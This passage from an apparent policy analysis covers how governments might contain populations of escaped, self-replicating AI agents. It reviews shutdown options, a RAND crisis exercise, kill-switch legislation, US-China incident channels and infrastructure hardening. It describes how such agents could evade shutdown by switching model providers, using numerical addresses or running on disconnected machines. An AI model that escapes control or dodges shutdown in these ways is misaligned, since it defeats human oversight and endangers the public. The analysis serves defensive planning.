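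Many of Vermeer's objections depend on the AI being brilliant or the measure being global. Others would also apply to a limited measure against a weak population of agents, as the table shows. The last column goes beyond Vermeer's analysis.

| Option | Objection in the extreme scenario | Objection to a smaller version |
|---|---|---|
| Digital vermin | The AI could adapt faster or remove them | They use people's machines without consent and need their own clean-up |
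| Hunter-killer AI | Human control could make it too weak | It could delete legitimate software or escape control |
| Routing shutdown | The AI could set up its own routes | Copies on disconnected machines keep running |
| DNS shutdown | The AI could use numerical addresses | Agents can move to another name, as Kimwolf did |
| Physical disconnection | Traffic could take too many other paths | Innocent customers on the same connection lose service |
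| Electromagnetic pulse | It could start a nuclear war | No useful smaller version exists |

Defenders already use small versions of several of these measures. Police seize individual domains, and some ISPs quarantine customers with infected devices. These actions don't require control of the whole internet, and defenders can reverse them if they make a mistake.

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, make a similar distinction based on where an AI is running. Shutting it down is fairly simple if it runs only in data centers that someone can locate, but they don't know whether it is technically possible once the AI has spread widely across personal computers. They also suggest preparing fail-safes for systems such as stock markets and power grids, to limit the damage even if nobody can find the AI.

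### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

Vermeer's paper covers what is technically possible, while *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) examines what officials might choose to do. Starting in spring 2025, RAND ran the same two-hour exercise four times with a total of 50 people. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The participants played senior members of the US National Security Council advising the president.

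In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks were reported around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. By the second turn, set a week later, investigators had confirmed that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading worldwide and taking over factories, and their motives were unknown.

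The participants' choices depended heavily on who they thought was responsible:

- If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deter or preempt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait.
- If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China.
- If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks.

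These responses conflict because the United States could hardly mobilize against China while asking for its help. Some participants therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

The Hugging Face attack later showed that attribution could be a real problem, since OpenAI did not identify the agents as its own until a week after the intrusion ended. A feral population might have no developer to supply the missing evidence, so officials could wait much longer than the week the exercise allowed.

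Participants also found that the government lacked many of the capabilities they wanted. It could not shut down selected robots and vehicles without help from the companies that made or operated them, some of them abroad. It had no quick way to analyze an unfamiliar AI model, determine who had built it or tell an accident from an attack. Participants wanted ways to strike back at the AI, backups for essential services, and communications that would work if the AI had compromised the phone network. They also asked for a private channel to China for discussing rogue AI before a crisis.

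In two of the exercises, some participants thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous devices, while others worried that civilians would destroy equipment needed for the response.

The exercise is better evidence of what officials would want than of what would work. In the scenario, the agents were already everywhere, and nobody tested whether a targeted shutdown would have stopped them. No one appears to have played the Chinese government, whose cooperation was central to the preferred response. The participants' interest in the AI's motives may also be less relevant to a feral population, because thousands of independent copies would have no leader to negotiate with.

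### Who could order a shutdown

Even if officials agreed on a response, they might be unable to carry it out. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut an escaped AI's electricity fast enough. If companies refused to act, officials would realistically have to go to court. Backup power would be another obstacle, since it kept data centers running when they lost their grid connection in two recent cases.

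Colgan and colleagues think officials would be most willing to cut power when an AI is moderately dangerous and runs on hardware they can identify. That could describe a feral agent on a few GPU servers, but not one on thousands of household devices. They also criticize current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop an AI instead of how to do it.

The most developed proposal is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it was still in committee in late November. The bill would require companies to be able to stop their most powerful systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. A company that defied an emergency order could face fines of $20 million a day.

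The bill would do little about most feral agents. It covers only systems that cost more than $100 million to train, and it applies to companies that offer these systems to others only if they earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The small open-weight models that could run on household devices would almost certainly fall below these limits. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, and a population that doubles every 2.8 days would grow about 40-fold in that time.

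An order to a large model provider could stop personality self-replicators that use its model, but it would also cut off every honest customer. The agents could then switch providers, because an agent's harness can replace one model with another, as the law professor Thinh Nguyen points out in *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet*. He argues that only shutting down the entire internet would guarantee success. But the harness would survive that too, and defenders don't need a guarantee if they can remove copies faster than new ones appear.

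Other US proposals have also made slow progress. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports that the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track the AI Emergency Button Act on September 16. According to NDTV Profit's *AI 'Kill Switch'*, the bill would require developers to maintain a shutdown mechanism that they control. Neither approach helps much against an agent that no developer controls.

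### Cooperation across borders

An American order would not bind most of the foreign companies and device owners whose machines a feral population could use. The United States and China have started to discuss this kind of danger. After a summit in September 2026, they announced a regular dialogue on AI risks and a channel to communicate about incidents, as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports. The channel is close to the private one that RAND's participants wanted.

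The agreement is a clear change from 2024. When the two countries met in Switzerland that year, the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). The newspaper attributes the new interest to alarm in both capitals over Anthropic's Mythos model.

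The channel was still far from ready in mid-November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements did not explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says both governments would first need to require their companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on when to notify each other.

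Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an attack that closes a hospital. A population of feral agents could spread quietly for months without causing such harm. Triolo's suggested threshold, an alert when an agent gains unauthorized access to a website, would provide earlier warning but would still miss agents that pay for everything they use.

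A channel between two countries would also miss many affected machines. ISPs and police in countries such as Brazil and India, where Kimwolf infected many devices, would have to join any clean-up.

### Preparing smaller, reversible measures

Vermeer assumes that officials would have no time to negotiate with partners once a crisis began. He concludes that if officials coordinated with partners beforehand, they could use faster local, regional and national responses instead of risky global ones. For a feral population, the faster responses could include isolating a data center, pausing new server rentals or cutting off infected home connections.

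Small measures are useful partly because officials can take them on weaker evidence. Suppose acting today would prevent $10 billion of damage if a suspected population is real. A $100 million pause is worthwhile if the chance that the population is real is above 1%, but a $5 billion shutdown is worthwhile only if that chance is above 50%. Waiting for that much certainty would give the population time to grow.

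They may also work better. If the 11,000 copies in the earlier example all rented servers and providers paused new rentals for ten days, the internet would still work, so the providers could search for the copies they already host. If they removed copies at a rate of 0.5 a day, about 75 would remain, compared with 6,700 after the internet shutdown. This assumes that the agents could not move to a provider outside the pause or break into other machines.

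Even a short pause would cause problems. It might keep a new company from launching its website or a hospital from getting extra servers it urgently needs. Governments would have to decide in advance who could order a pause, when it would end, and how customers could get an exception. The companies involved should also practice, because they can't carry out an order to isolate a data center unless someone knows which cable or backup generator to disconnect.

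Participants in two of RAND's exercises raised security and civil rights concerns about shutdown switches for robots and vehicles. A criminal who gained access to such a switch could disable thousands of machines, and a government could misuse it against protesters. Requiring several people to approve each use would reduce both dangers but slow the response.

### Is hardening worth the effort?

In a separate RAND project, Vermeer and Heitzenrater propose in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* that security measures could still be useful against an AI far more intelligent than people, because even such an AI would be subject to the limits of physics and computation. Safeguards would not have to be perfect if they made an attack slower and more expensive and gave defenders more chances to notice it.

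*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on that project, is more skeptical. It points out that people have already defeated many of the proposed safeguards. The Stuxnet worm, for instance, reached computers that had no internet connection. Better protection could also take years to install, and there are far too many weapons, factories and utilities to secure quickly.

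The commentary still supports trying to protect the targets, because this works regardless of who built the AI or why it is dangerous. Safety training offers no such protection once a model's weights are public.

The skeptical arguments are strongest when the agent is a superintelligence. Much simpler obstacles have already hindered current software, such as the email requirement that delayed Claude Mythos 5 and the login lockout that kept Mirai out of one camera. A more capable agent might overcome both, but they cost little and would also stop some ordinary criminals, so they would be worthwhile even if no feral population appeared.
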